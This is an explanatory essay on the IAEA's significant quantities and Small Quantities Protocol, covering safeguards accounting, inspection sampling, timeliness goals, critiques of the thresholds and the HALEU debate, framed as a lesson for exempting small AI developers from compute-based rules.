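# The IAEA's Small Quantities Protocol and Significant Quantities, and What They Teach About Exempting Small AI Developers and States

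## What do nuclear safeguards check, and why do quantities matter?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes civilian uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It calls these checks "safeguards". Inspectors plan their work so as to notice if a "significant quantity" of nuclear material goes missing, which is roughly the amount from which a bomb might be made. A state that holds less than a second limit, which is much smaller at least for the dangerous materials, can conclude a Small Quantities Protocol with the IAEA. This addition to the state's safeguards agreement suspends most of the checks.

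### What a state promises

Both quantities belong to a system that grew out of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and agrees to let the IAEA verify the promise. The treaty also protects each party's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so a state without nuclear weapons may run reactors and even enrich uranium. The IAEA has no general power to object to such activities, but it can check where the nuclear material is, how much there is, and whether the figures add up, much as a financial auditor would.

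Each state concludes its own comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Since 1972 these agreements have followed one model, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972). Under the model, the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, on its own territory or under its control anywhere else. The IAEA has the right and the obligation to apply them.

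"Nuclear material" means uranium, plutonium and thorium, in the forms that the IAEA's founding statute lists. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, a lighter isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in a uranium bomb. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235. Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 is low enriched uranium, which includes ordinary power-reactor fuel; at 20% and above it is highly enriched uranium. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms in uranium fuel inside a running reactor, and a reprocessing plant can then separate it from the spent fuel. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) classes plutonium and highly enriched uranium as direct-use material, meaning that they can be made into weapons without further enrichment or irradiation. Natural and low enriched uranium are indirect-use material. Ordinary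 accounting starts once uranium is pure enough for enrichment or for making fuel, so it does not cover ore in a mine.

The word "facility" also has a technical meaning, and the exemption for small states depends on it. Reactors, fuel factories, enrichment and reprocessing plants and separate stores all count as facilities, as does any other place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. Effective kilograms weight material by how close it is to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 25 kilograms at 20% make one effective kilogram (25 × 0.2²), and so do 400 kilograms at 5%. Ten tonnes of natural uranium also make one effective kilogram. A university laboratory with a few grams of enriched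 uranium is therefore not a facility, although the state must still include the material in its accounts.

### Accounts and inspectors

The state sends the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement enters into force. It then runs a national accounting system, reports changes in its stocks monthly and keeps the records for at least five years. The IAEA verifies the state's figures, partly by taking its own measurements.

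A hypothetical fuel plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 180, so its books should show 520 kilograms. The staff stop work, measure everything on the premises and find 519.2. The missing 0.8 kilograms is called "material unaccounted for" (MUF). Inspectors cannot tell from that figure alone whether somebody took the uranium, whether it is stuck inside pipes or whether the scales were slightly off. Under the IAEA model, the technical result of verification is this figure for each accounting area and period, along with its limits of accuracy. Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases can expect a gap every year. The IAEA glossary lists "diversion into MUF", in which a thief hides the loss within ordinary measurement error, among the known ways to conceal a theft.

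Seals and cameras back up the accounts, because inspectors do not need to reweigh a sealed container that nobody has opened. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states in 2025, along with nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals.

Inspectors make three kinds of visit under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Ad hoc inspections come first. Inspectors use them to check the state's initial report and any changes since, and to identify material that is about to leave the state or has just arrived. Until the state and the IAEA agree on detailed arrangements for the state's sites, inspectors on an ad hoc visit may go to any location where the initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material.

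Routine inspections follow once those arrangements exist. They make up most of the IAEA's inspections, according to *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records and check the location, identity, quantity and composition of the material. They have less access than on an ad hoc visit and can see only the records and a set of agreed "strategic points". The limit on routine inspections depends on the quantity of material. If a site's stock and its yearly throughput both stay at or below five effective kilograms, the IAEA model allows at most one routine inspection a year. For a reactor above that size, the ceiling is a sixth of a man-year, or 50 inspector-days.

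The IAEA can make a special inspection when a state reports an unusual loss, or when the IAEA judges that the information it has, including the state's own explanations, is not enough for it to do its job. Special inspections can reach places that routine ones cannot, but the IAEA must first consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access. If the state refuses, the dispute goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors or to arbitration, and the Board can call on the state to act at once if it finds the matter essential and urgent. This power is strong on paper, but in practice a government with something to hide has room to argue and delay.

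### Undeclared material and the Additional Protocol

An audit of declared stocks misses undeclared ones. A comprehensive safeguards agreement legally covers all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not, but inspectors spent their time where the declared material was. Iraq and North Korea showed in the early 1990s how much inspectors could overlook this way, and in a booklet on strengthened safeguards the IAEA concludes that verification must also deal with possible undeclared material and activities.

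Some of the remedies needed new legal authority. In May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can conclude on top of its safeguards agreement. It gives the IAEA access to more places and more information, including descriptions of the state's uranium mines and of certain nuclear waste that is no longer in the ordinary accounts. The state also has to report the quantities, uses and locations of material that the IAEA had exempted from safeguards because the amounts were small.

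### What the yearly conclusion asserts

Each year the IAEA draws a safeguards conclusion for each state. For 75 states in 2024, it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". The IAEA calls this the broader conclusion, and draws it only for states that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, after an evaluation finds no sign of undeclared material or activities. For another 61 states with an Additional Protocol, where that evaluation was still going on, and for 31 states without one, it concluded only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. This conclusion is much weaker because it leaves open whether the state has undeclared material.

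Eight more states received narrower conclusions under other types of agreement: the five nuclear-weapon states, which voluntarily offer some civilian sites for inspection, and India, Israel and Pakistan, where safeguards apply only to particular items. In total, the IAEA drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards that year. It drew none for the other 15, all of which had a Small Quantities Protocol with the original 1974 wording.

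When the IAEA draws no conclusion about a state, it is not accusing that state of wrongdoing. The cause can be the legal text, as with those 15 states, or events on the ground. In a June 2026 statement to the Board on the results for 2025, the EU noted that the IAEA could draw no conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities, and blamed Iran's lack of cooperation. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, as the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Ukraine missed the broader conclusion because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from some of its declared material. According to the IAEA glossary, even a favourable conclusion offers only "credible assurances", because absolute assurance is impossible.

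### Two lines, for two purposes

Under paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, safeguards aim at the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and at deterring such diversion through the risk of early detection. Because of the phrase "purposes unknown", the IAEA does not need to find a weapons workshop if material has gone somewhere the state cannot explain. What counts as "timely" depends on how quickly the material could be made into bomb components, which the IAEA estimates takes 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal and 3 to 12 months for low enriched uranium.

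INFCIRC/153 defines nineteen terms, including "batch" and "adjustment", but not "significant quantities". The amount that counts as significant had to come from elsewhere, and for plutonium it is now eight kilograms. Inspectors need such a number because measurements are never exact, so at a large plant they could never confirm that nothing was missing. Once they know what size of loss they must be able to detect, they can decide how often to visit and how much to measure.

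The significant quantity is the size of diversion that inspectors must not miss, and it is the same for every state, large or small. It is not an allowance, so a state with four kilograms of plutonium, half a significant quantity, still has to declare all of it, in accounts kept in grams.

A state qualifies for the Small Quantities Protocol if its total holdings of nuclear material are within set limits (no more than about a kilogram of plutonium, for instance) and none of the material is in a facility. Most of the procedures in its safeguards agreement are then "held in abeyance", meaning suspended until the state no longer qualifies. Its promise not to divert material stays in force throughout. According to UNIDIR, the protocol was meant to spare both the IAEA and states without a significant nuclear programme a burden that seemed pointless.

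The two thresholds serve different purposes, so they fail in different ways. If the significant quantity is too high, a state could remove enough material for a bomb while inspectors still met their targets. The exemption can fail even if its limit is sensible, because someone still has to know that the state is below the limit, and the exemption may suspend the checks that would establish this.

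### Why AI policy looks here

Rules for artificial intelligence also set thresholds by quantity. The usual measure is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication). Other proposals count chips, often in H100-equivalents, which rate each AI chip by its computing power relative to Nvidia's H100. Like the significant quantity, a threshold can mark what nobody should be able to do unnoticed. It can also serve as a de minimis exemption, which releases parties from duties because their activity is too small to matter, as the Small Quantities Protocol does for states. There seems to be no published work that applies the protocol to AI in detail, so that part of the comparison rests on analogy.

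## What is a significant quantity, and how do inspectors use it?

The IAEA uses the term "significant quantity" (SQ) for the approximate amount of material at which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary has a figure for each kind of material:

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium |
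| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes of thorium |

Uranium-233 forms from thorium inside a reactor, and depleted uranium is what remains after an enrichment plant removes some of the uranium-235. The plutonium figure does not apply to plutonium that is at least 80% plutonium-238.

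An SQ of enriched uranium is defined by its uranium-235 content, so its total weight depends on the enrichment. At 20% enrichment or above, an SQ contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which works out to 125 kilograms of uranium at 20%, 41.7 at 60% and about 28 at 90%. Below 20%, an SQ contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, according to an Associated Press report in Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), and about 1,667 kilograms of that uranium make one SQ. An SQ of natural uranium is ten tonnes, which contain about 70 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly the same as the 75 kilograms for low-enriched uranium.

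The weight of uranium in one SQ drops from about 375 kilograms just below 20% enrichment to 125 kilograms at 20%. Two drums on either side of that line may be almost identical, yet the IAEA counts one as three times as much as the other in its planning. This is one of several reasons critics dispute the values.

### Neither a critical mass nor a minimum

A critical mass is the smallest amount of a material that can sustain a chain reaction, and it varies with the material's shape, density and surroundings. When the IAEA adopted the significant quantity (SQ), it allowed for the material a state would inevitably lose while turning what it had diverted into finished metal parts. The IAEA warns in its glossary not to confuse an SQ with a critical mass.

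The amount of material needed for a bomb depends on the builder's skill and on how much material gets lost, so any single figure rests on assumptions about the builder. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, says people are wrong to describe the SQ as the least material that makes a bomb or as the amount in one Nagasaki-type bomb. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and, as Moore reports, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8.

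So a state that diverted six kilograms of plutonium would have less than the IAEA's significant quantity but might still have enough for a weapon. It would also have broken its safeguards agreement.

### Where the numbers came from

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, traces the numbers missing from INFCIRC/153 to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts that advises the IAEA. After several years of work, the panel concluded that the stated aim of safeguards needed four figures: how much material matters, how soon inspectors should notice a loss, how likely they should be to notice it, and how often they may raise a false alarm.

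In 1977 the panel sent its estimates to the IAEA's director of safeguards. It described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and judging the results, not as requirements. The IAEA accepted them on those terms and later put them in its glossary, first published in 1980. Moore quotes the physicist Edwin Lyman, who found the uranium figures of 25 and 75 kilograms in that first edition. Both remain after three revisions, almost fifty years after the panel proposed them as provisional.

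The glossary has no legal status, as the IAEA points out in its foreword. States have not signed up to the SQ and cannot breach it, because it is a figure the agency applies to its own work.

The significant quantity shapes much of the agency's work. Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA drew up its Safeguards Criteria, which set out what inspectors check at each type of facility, how often and how thoroughly. In writing them, the IAEA assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, regardless of what the agency knew about that state. Eight kilograms of plutonium therefore mattered as much in a country with one research reactor as in one with fifty power stations.

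Since the early 2000s the IAEA has increasingly planned its work state by state. Its analysts list the ways a state could obtain enough material for a bomb, for example by diverting declared spent fuel, secretly separating the plutonium and turning it into metal at a hidden site. Each route is defined as ending with one SQ of metal. The agency now tailors its inspections to each state but still uses the same SQ values for all of them.

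### Iran's uranium, counted in significant quantities

The best-known current use of the SQ is for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, a June 2026 report to the Board of Governors, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the agency stopped its verification work in the country.

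Sixty percent of 440.9 kilograms is 264.5 kilograms of uranium-235, and dividing by 25 gives 10.6 SQs. This may be slightly high, because some of the uranium could be a little below 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the total, which alone comes to 10.4 SQs. The E3's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), a statement to the Board by France, Germany and the United Kingdom, also gives a figure of "more than ten" SQs.

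Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Associated Press that Iran's uranium stock could allow it to build as many as ten bombs, though he added that this did not mean Iran had one. His figure matches the number of SQs in the stock, but an SQ is a planning figure. The actual number of weapons could be higher or lower, depending on their design and how much uranium Iran lost in making them.

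An SQ count reflects enrichment as well as weight. Iran held 9,040.5 kilograms of enriched uranium as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. The 60% material was less than a twentieth of that weight but about two thirds of the total in SQs. The 6,024.4 kilograms enriched up to 5% came to four SQs at most, and the 2,391.1 kilograms enriched up to 2% came to little more than half of one.

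Iran also had 184.1 kilograms enriched "up to 20%", the point where the rule changes. That amounted to 1.5 SQs if all of it was at exactly 20%, but half an SQ if it was a fraction of a percent lower.

These figures are all as of June 2025. The IAEA wrote in its June 2026 report that it could not give the current size, composition or location of the enriched uranium, and in November 2026 it was still using the estimate of 440.9 kilograms, as Naharnet reports.

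### How often inspectors have to look

The IAEA turns the SQ into a work plan for inspectors by setting two goals for a facility. To meet the quantity goal, inspectors must be able to conclude that, over an accounting period (usually a year), no SQ has gone missing and nobody has secretly produced or separated direct-use material there. This goal covers a state that takes a little at a time until it has enough. The timeliness goal covers a state that takes a whole SQ at once, and it requires inspectors to return during the year.

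How often they come back depends on how fast the state could use what it took. The IAEA estimates a "conversion time" for each form of material, and the glossary edition in force in 2005, which Cochran quotes, has the matching goals:

| Material | Time to make finished metal parts for a bomb | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
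| The same materials as oxides or other pure compounds, or in fresh mixed-oxide fuel | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low enriched and natural uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The conversion times assume that a state already has all the plants it needs, has rehearsed the process with dummy parts, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part of the weapon. They exclude the time to move the material and assemble the weapon. The goals in the table apply to states that have no Additional Protocol in force or for which the IAEA has not drawn the broader conclusion. For other states, the agency may accept longer intervals.

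For metal, the goal is longer than the conversion time, which puzzled Cochran. He thought the conversion estimate of 7 to 10 days was reasonable because, by his estimate, Los Alamos needed nine days or less in 1945 to make the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have its parts finished about three weeks before the next one. He also objected that even a month leaves too little time for diplomacy, since the agency's staff must write a report, the Board must consider it, and the Board must then turn to the UN Security Council. He added that tight resources and resistance from member states kept actual inspections less frequent than the goals.

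The objection's arithmetic is right, but the goals are still somewhat useful. A state planning a diversion has to expect inspectors to find out within weeks, which may deter it. Detection within a month is less likely to give other governments time to stop a weapon. They would have more time if the material were low enriched uranium, because the state would still have to enrich it further, which takes months.

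Heinonen (2017), who once headed the IAEA's safeguards department, writes that in practice the agency gives the quantity goal more weight than the timeliness goal when judging its own results. It can therefore excuse a missed visit more easily than a material balance that was never closed.

The agency has missed its timeliness goal in Iran. It aims to detect the diversion of one SQ of highly enriched uranium within one month, but by mid-November 2026 inspectors had not seen Iran's 60% uranium for seventeen months. On 30 July 2025, nearly seven weeks after the attacks began, the agency sent Iran a letter reminding it of this goal and noting that verification was overdue, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The February 2026 report of the same title describes timeliness goals as performance targets for the agency's own effort, and adds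 that the longer inspectors cannot verify the stock, the greater the risk that the agency cannot give any assurance about it.

### How many items they have to check

Once inspectors are on site, they have to decide how much to measure. Suppose a state declares a store of 200 cans, each holding half a kilogram of plutonium. To remove one SQ of 8 kilograms, the state would have to empty 16 cans, and it would presumably refill them with something else. Inspectors could be certain of finding a dummy by measuring almost every can, but that would take a long time. Instead, they can pick cans at random.

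If they pick *n* of the 200 cans, any one dummy escapes them with a probability of 1 − *n*/200. All 16 dummies escape with a probability of roughly (1 − *n*/200)^16. The IAEA decides in advance what chance of missing the diversion it will accept and writes it as β. For a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the rule that the IAEA prints in its glossary (in slightly different letters):

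*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*r*))

*N* is the number of items in the store, and *r* is the number of items that make up one SQ. Inspectors round both *r* and *n*, the number of items they check, up to whole numbers. In the example, 0.1 to the power of 1/16 is 0.866, and (1 − 0.866) × 200 is 26.8, so they check 27 cans.

The formula is approximate because each can inspectors pick changes the odds for the rest. The exact probability of finding at least one dummy among 27 cans is about 91%, so the formula understates the chance of detection.

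The IAEA commonly works with three levels of detection probability: 20%, 50% and 90%. The number of cans to check depends on that level and on the size of the SQ:

| SQ for plutonium | Cans that make up one SQ | Cans to check for 20% | For 50% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg (IAEA) | 16 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 kg (US Department of Energy) | 8 | 6 | 17 | 51 |
| 1 kg | 2 | 22 | 59 | 137 |

The last row is close to a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, Cochran's organisation, to cut the SQs for direct-use material by a factor of about eight. In the middle row, inspectors round the calculated value of 50.02 up to 51.

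Checking 27 of the 200 cans is enough because the state has to tamper with many cans to get its 8 kilograms, and inspectors need to find only one of them. A smaller SQ means fewer altered cans, so inspectors have to check more of the store. At 1 kilogram, the state needs to empty only two cans, and inspectors have to check more than two thirds of the store to be 90% sure of finding one. This extra checking is the main practical drawback of a lower SQ, and it applies to any store of countable things, including AI chips.

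Large items increase the share that inspectors must check, just as a small SQ does. An Oak Ridge study that Cochran cites implies that one spent fuel assembly from a common type of power reactor contains about 5 kilograms of plutonium, so two assemblies make up an SQ. In a storage pond with 500 assemblies, the rule again calls for checking 68% of them, or 342. Seals and cameras are much cheaper than repeating such a check at every visit.

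The number of checks also grows with the size of the store. With the SQ at 8 kilograms, a store of 2,000 half-kilogram cans needs 269 checks for the same 90% chance of detection, ten times as many as the store of 200. The work therefore falls mostly on states with a lot of material.

All of this assumes that the state empties whole cans, but it could instead take half the plutonium from each of 32 cans. Inspectors would then need to pick only 14 cans to have a 90% chance of hitting one of the 32. But they would need a more exact measurement, because a quick instrument that only confirms the presence of plutonium would not detect that a can was half empty. If the state took 40 grams from each of the 200 cans, inspectors would need to measure only one can, provided that their instrument could reliably detect an 8% shortfall.

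Inspectors therefore split their sample, checking many cans with a fast method, fewer with a more precise one and a handful with the most precise. The actual detection probability is the chance of picking a tampered can multiplied by the chance that the instrument detects the tampering, and it can fall short of the nominal 90%.

Moore writes that if the IAEA cut the plutonium SQ from 8 to 4 kilograms, it would need to inspect about twice as often, which would have a huge effect on the budget of an agency already short of money. His reasoning fits a plant that produces plutonium steadily, because half the quantity builds up in half the time. In a store like the one above, the material is already there. Inspectors would still visit monthly, because the conversion time sets that interval, but they would check nearly twice as many cans per visit, so the work would roughly double there too.

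### Powders, liquids and very small stocks

Inspectors can use sampling for items they can count, but much of the material in a reprocessing plant is in pipes and tanks. There, they depend on the yearly balance and the gap between the recorded and measured amounts, called "material unaccounted for". The SQ sets how accurate the measurements have to be.

The standard deviation of that gap, σ, is the typical size of the measurement error in the whole balance. The IAEA usually wants a false alarm rate of about 1%, so it should react only when the gap exceeds 2.33σ, assuming the errors follow a normal distribution. If the state has taken 8 kilograms, the gap will scatter around 8 kilograms, and it must exceed the alarm level nine times in ten. This requires 8 kilograms to be at least 2.33σ + 1.28σ, so σ can be no larger than about 2.2 kilograms.

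A small reprocessing plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year separates about 800 kilograms of plutonium, since such fuel is about 1% plutonium. Its balance would need a σ below 0.3% of throughput. Cochran put the usual gap at reprocessing plants at 0.5% to 1% of throughput. For this plant, that is 4 to 8 kilograms a year, or 0.5 to 1 SQ, even without any theft.

Some commercial plants are ten times larger, and there the ordinary gap would be five to ten SQs, while the permissible σ would be under 0.03% of throughput. Cochran's figures date from 2005 and better instruments help, but the improvement would have to be more than tenfold. He concluded that a state with a large plant could divert an SQ in about a month without it showing in the accounts. The IAEA notes in its glossary that the chance of detecting such a diversion is low where the uncertainty is large. Inspectors at such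 plants cannot meet the quantity goal with the yearly balance alone and have to watch the process as well.

The SQ has a different weakness when a store is small. If a store holds only eight of the half-kilogram cans, or 4 kilograms in total, nobody can remove 8 kilograms from it, and the sampling rule does not apply. Under a strict reading, there would seem to be no reason to check such a store.

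The IAEA's definition of an abrupt diversion includes removing less than one SQ if that is a large part of the declared stock. Its analysts also look at a state's sites together, because two stores with 4 kilograms of plutonium each hold one SQ between them. To do this, they need to know what the state has at every site, including the small ones.

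## Is the significant quantity set too high?

Critics have asked the IAEA to lower its significant quantities since the mid-1990s. The most radical proposal came from Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. According to Cochran's 2005 paper, the NRDC judged the values for direct-use material "not technically valid or defensible" and proposed dividing them by about eight, to one kilogram of plutonium and about three kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

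The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms for plutonium, which is between the NRDC's figure and the IAEA's. The department's figure applies to stocks that it guards itself, so it can choose a strict one and pay for the guards. The IAEA monitors material held by others, using money that its member states have to approve.

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington think tank, continues to make this complaint. Its director, Sokolski, calls the significant quantities "overly generous" in *IAEA Inspections and Safeguards* (2025) and wants the IAEA to update them along with its conversion times and timeliness goals.

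Defenders of the current values have three replies of unequal strength. One is that the significant quantity (SQ) allows for losses in processing. It describes what a state would have to take, while the NRDC estimated what a weapon contains, so some gap is natural. An eightfold gap is much harder to explain by losses, because seven eighths of the plutonium would have to be wasted. The IAEA's own conversion times assume a well-prepared state, which would be unlikely to waste that much.

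A defender can also argue that the value concerns a state's first device, made by people who have never built one. That is a fair reason for a high figure in countries new to the technology, but the IAEA applies the same eight kilograms to countries with decades of experience handling plutonium.

The remaining reply is that lower values cost money, and it carries the most weight with the governments that would have to pay.

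### What a lower value would cost

Moore estimated that halving the significant quantity for plutonium would double the inspections. As the store of plutonium cans showed, that is closer to right for the number of items inspectors check than for the number of visits, which depends on conversion times.

Even the number of checks does not always double when the significant quantity is halved. In a store of 2,000 half-kilogram cans, a cut from 8 to 4 kilograms raises the number of checks needed for a 90% chance of detection from 269 to 501, close to Moore's factor of two. In a pond with 500 spent fuel assemblies, each containing about 5 kilograms of plutonium, the number rises from 342 to 450, about a third more. A further cut to 1 kilogram would raise the number to 1,368 in the store but would not change it in the pond, where a single assembly already holds more than 4 kilograms.

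The frequency of inspections has changed a great deal while the SQ has stayed the same. Laura Rockwood, a lawyer who negotiated safeguards agreements for the IAEA until 2013, writes in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the agency could cut inspections at a power reactor running on low enriched uranium from four a year to one, once it was sure that the state had no undeclared reprocessing. Australia's foreign ministry reports in *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards* that the timeliness goal for spent fuel was extended to match, from three months to a year. The significant quantity of plutonium stayed at 8 kilograms throughout.

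Moore's claim could still prove right for another reason. Cochran points out that much lower SQs could significantly alter the estimated conversion times, presumably because a small batch is faster to process than a large one. Shorter conversion times would give the IAEA a reason to visit more often, but it would not have to, since its timeliness goal for plutonium metal is already longer than the conversion time.

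A lower value would also bring in sites that now fall below the threshold. A laboratory with five kilograms of plutonium holds less than one SQ today but would hold more than one under the Department of Energy's figure. Moore's estimate leaves out the cost of adding such sites, which nobody can calculate without knowing how many there are.

The IAEA would have trouble finding the money. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection of papers *The Future of IAEA Safeguards*, the agency had 216,448 SQs under safeguards in 2019, at 1,324 facilities and other locations. It had €142.9 million for the work from its regular budget and €20.2 million from voluntary contributions, or about €750 a year for each SQ. Sokolski writes that between 1984 and 2019 the plutonium and highly enriched uranium under safeguards grew from 20 to 420 tonnes, while the verification budget grew only from about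 $70 million to $160 million. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* plans a regular budget of €442.1 million for all the agency's activities in 2026, with zero nominal growth, which means the budget does not rise even to match inflation.

Moore argues that any change to the values becomes a political fight over funding, whatever its technical merits. He does not conclude from this that the values are right. If a state could take enough material for a weapon without exceeding the limits of detection, he writes, the system has an arguable "hole", which governments should acknowledge and keep under review.

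There is also a case against a uniform cut. In a 2016 article in *The Nonproliferation Review* that Moore cites, Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko compared the IAEA's values with the categories that national regulators use. They found that the current values may leave some materials under-regulated, while others get disproportionately tight accounting, which takes up inspectors' time for little benefit.

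Plutonium shows how such a mismatch can arise. The IAEA treats nearly all plutonium alike, even though the mix of isotopes differs greatly between material made for weapons and material from fuel that has spent years in a power reactor. DFAT asks whether there is a case for separate classes, one for the plutonium most attractive to a weapons programme and another for plutonium that reactors have already recycled. Dividing every significant quantity by eight would tighten control over both.

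### How 20% became the line for uranium

For uranium, the dispute is mostly about the 20% enrichment line, where the SQ falls from 75 kilograms of uranium-235 to 25.

The origin of this line is obscure, but Brown and Glaser's *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* traces it to a 1954 American export decision. President Eisenhower had offered the year before to share civilian nuclear technology, and the National Security Council wanted to help other countries build research reactors. It specified that their fuel should be "of less than weapons grade", but the government had never officially defined weapons grade.

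Lawrence Hafstad, the director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote a memorandum to fill the gap. He regarded uranium enriched up to 10% as safe in any quantity, and uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% as safe only if no country held more than a certain total weight of it. Brown and Glaser think he settled on 20% as a compromise. Research reactors would run nearly as well on such fuel as on the much more highly enriched fuel used in the United States, and the weight limit would contain the added risk.

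The weight limit did not last. Hafstad had expected most customers to want very small reactors, but American companies sold larger ones, and the fuel for just one of these could use up most of a country's allowance. In 1958 the United States also dropped the enrichment limit and began to export weapon-grade uranium. By 1978 it had shipped almost 18 tons of highly enriched uranium as research reactor fuel.

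That year the United States started a programme to move research reactors back to low-enriched fuel. The programme revived the 20% figure but not the weight limit, which people had forgotten by then, according to Brown and Glaser. In 1980 an international study described enrichment of 20% or less as a "fully adequate isotopic barrier" against use in weapons. Hafstad had thought that level of enrichment was an adequate barrier only for small amounts of uranium.

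For decades this made little practical difference, because power reactors ran on uranium enriched to less than 5%. Many newer designs need fuel enriched to between 10% and just under 20%, called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) puts the amounts at hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes per project. Category I material requires the strictest physical protection. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that nobody has adequately considered what the switch to HALEU means for proliferation and nuclear terrorism.

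Ten tonnes of uranium enriched to 19.75% contain 1,975 kilograms of uranium-235, which the IAEA counts as about 26 SQs. At 20% enrichment, the same ten tonnes would count as 80. The timeliness goal for fresh fuel also shortens, from one year just below 20% to one month at 20%.

Lyman and four colleagues, including R. Scott Kemp of MIT and the physicist Richard Garwin, went further in the journal *Science* in June 2024. They found that HALEU can be used in a weapon without further enrichment, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024). If so, the IAEA's label of "indirect-use material" is wrong for the upper part of the range. The American Nuclear Society, which represents more than 10,000 nuclear professionals, disputed the article in its *Open letter to Science* after a technical review by its members.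 The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) noted that both sides recommended it evaluate the risk. In January 2025 the NNSA was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' post *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025).

In November 2025, Lyman returned to the subject with a declassified document, almost fifty years old, that helps explain how the IAEA's system began. According to Salisbury CND's *'HALEU' type of Uranium and Weapons risk* (2025), he thinks the document reinforces the concern about HALEU.

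Much of the case against the 20% line stands even if the American Nuclear Society is right about direct use. Enrichment gets easier as it goes on, because most of the uranium-238 is removed early. In DFAT's worked example, bringing natural uranium to 3.6%, a typical level for reactor fuel, takes about 64% of the work needed to reach 93%, and bringing it to 19.9% takes about 90%. A state with a working enrichment plant and a stock of HALEU at 19.9% therefore has about a tenth of the work left. The significant quantities are also inconsistent with each other. Cochran calculates that one SQ of uranium at the 20% boundary, counted at the lower-enriched rate, would yield roughly three SQs of highly enriched uranium after further enrichment. A state could therefore divert about a third of an SQ of this uranium and enrich it into a full SQ of highly enriched uranium.

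DFAT considers adding an intermediate class, which would remove the sudden threefold jump, or simply moving the boundary. It warns that a more elaborate scheme could make inspections rigid when the agency wants to use more judgment. The danger of HALEU also depends on who holds it. A state without an enrichment plant, declared or hidden, cannot do the last tenth of the enrichment work, but a new class would treat it the same as a state that can.

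### Where the goal is out of reach

A lower SQ helps only where inspectors can detect the loss of that amount. At a reprocessing plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% accounting gap is 80 kilograms, or ten SQs, so measurement alone cannot meet even the present goal. With the NRDC's value of one kilogram, the same gap would be 80 SQs, and inspectors would be no more likely to notice a theft.

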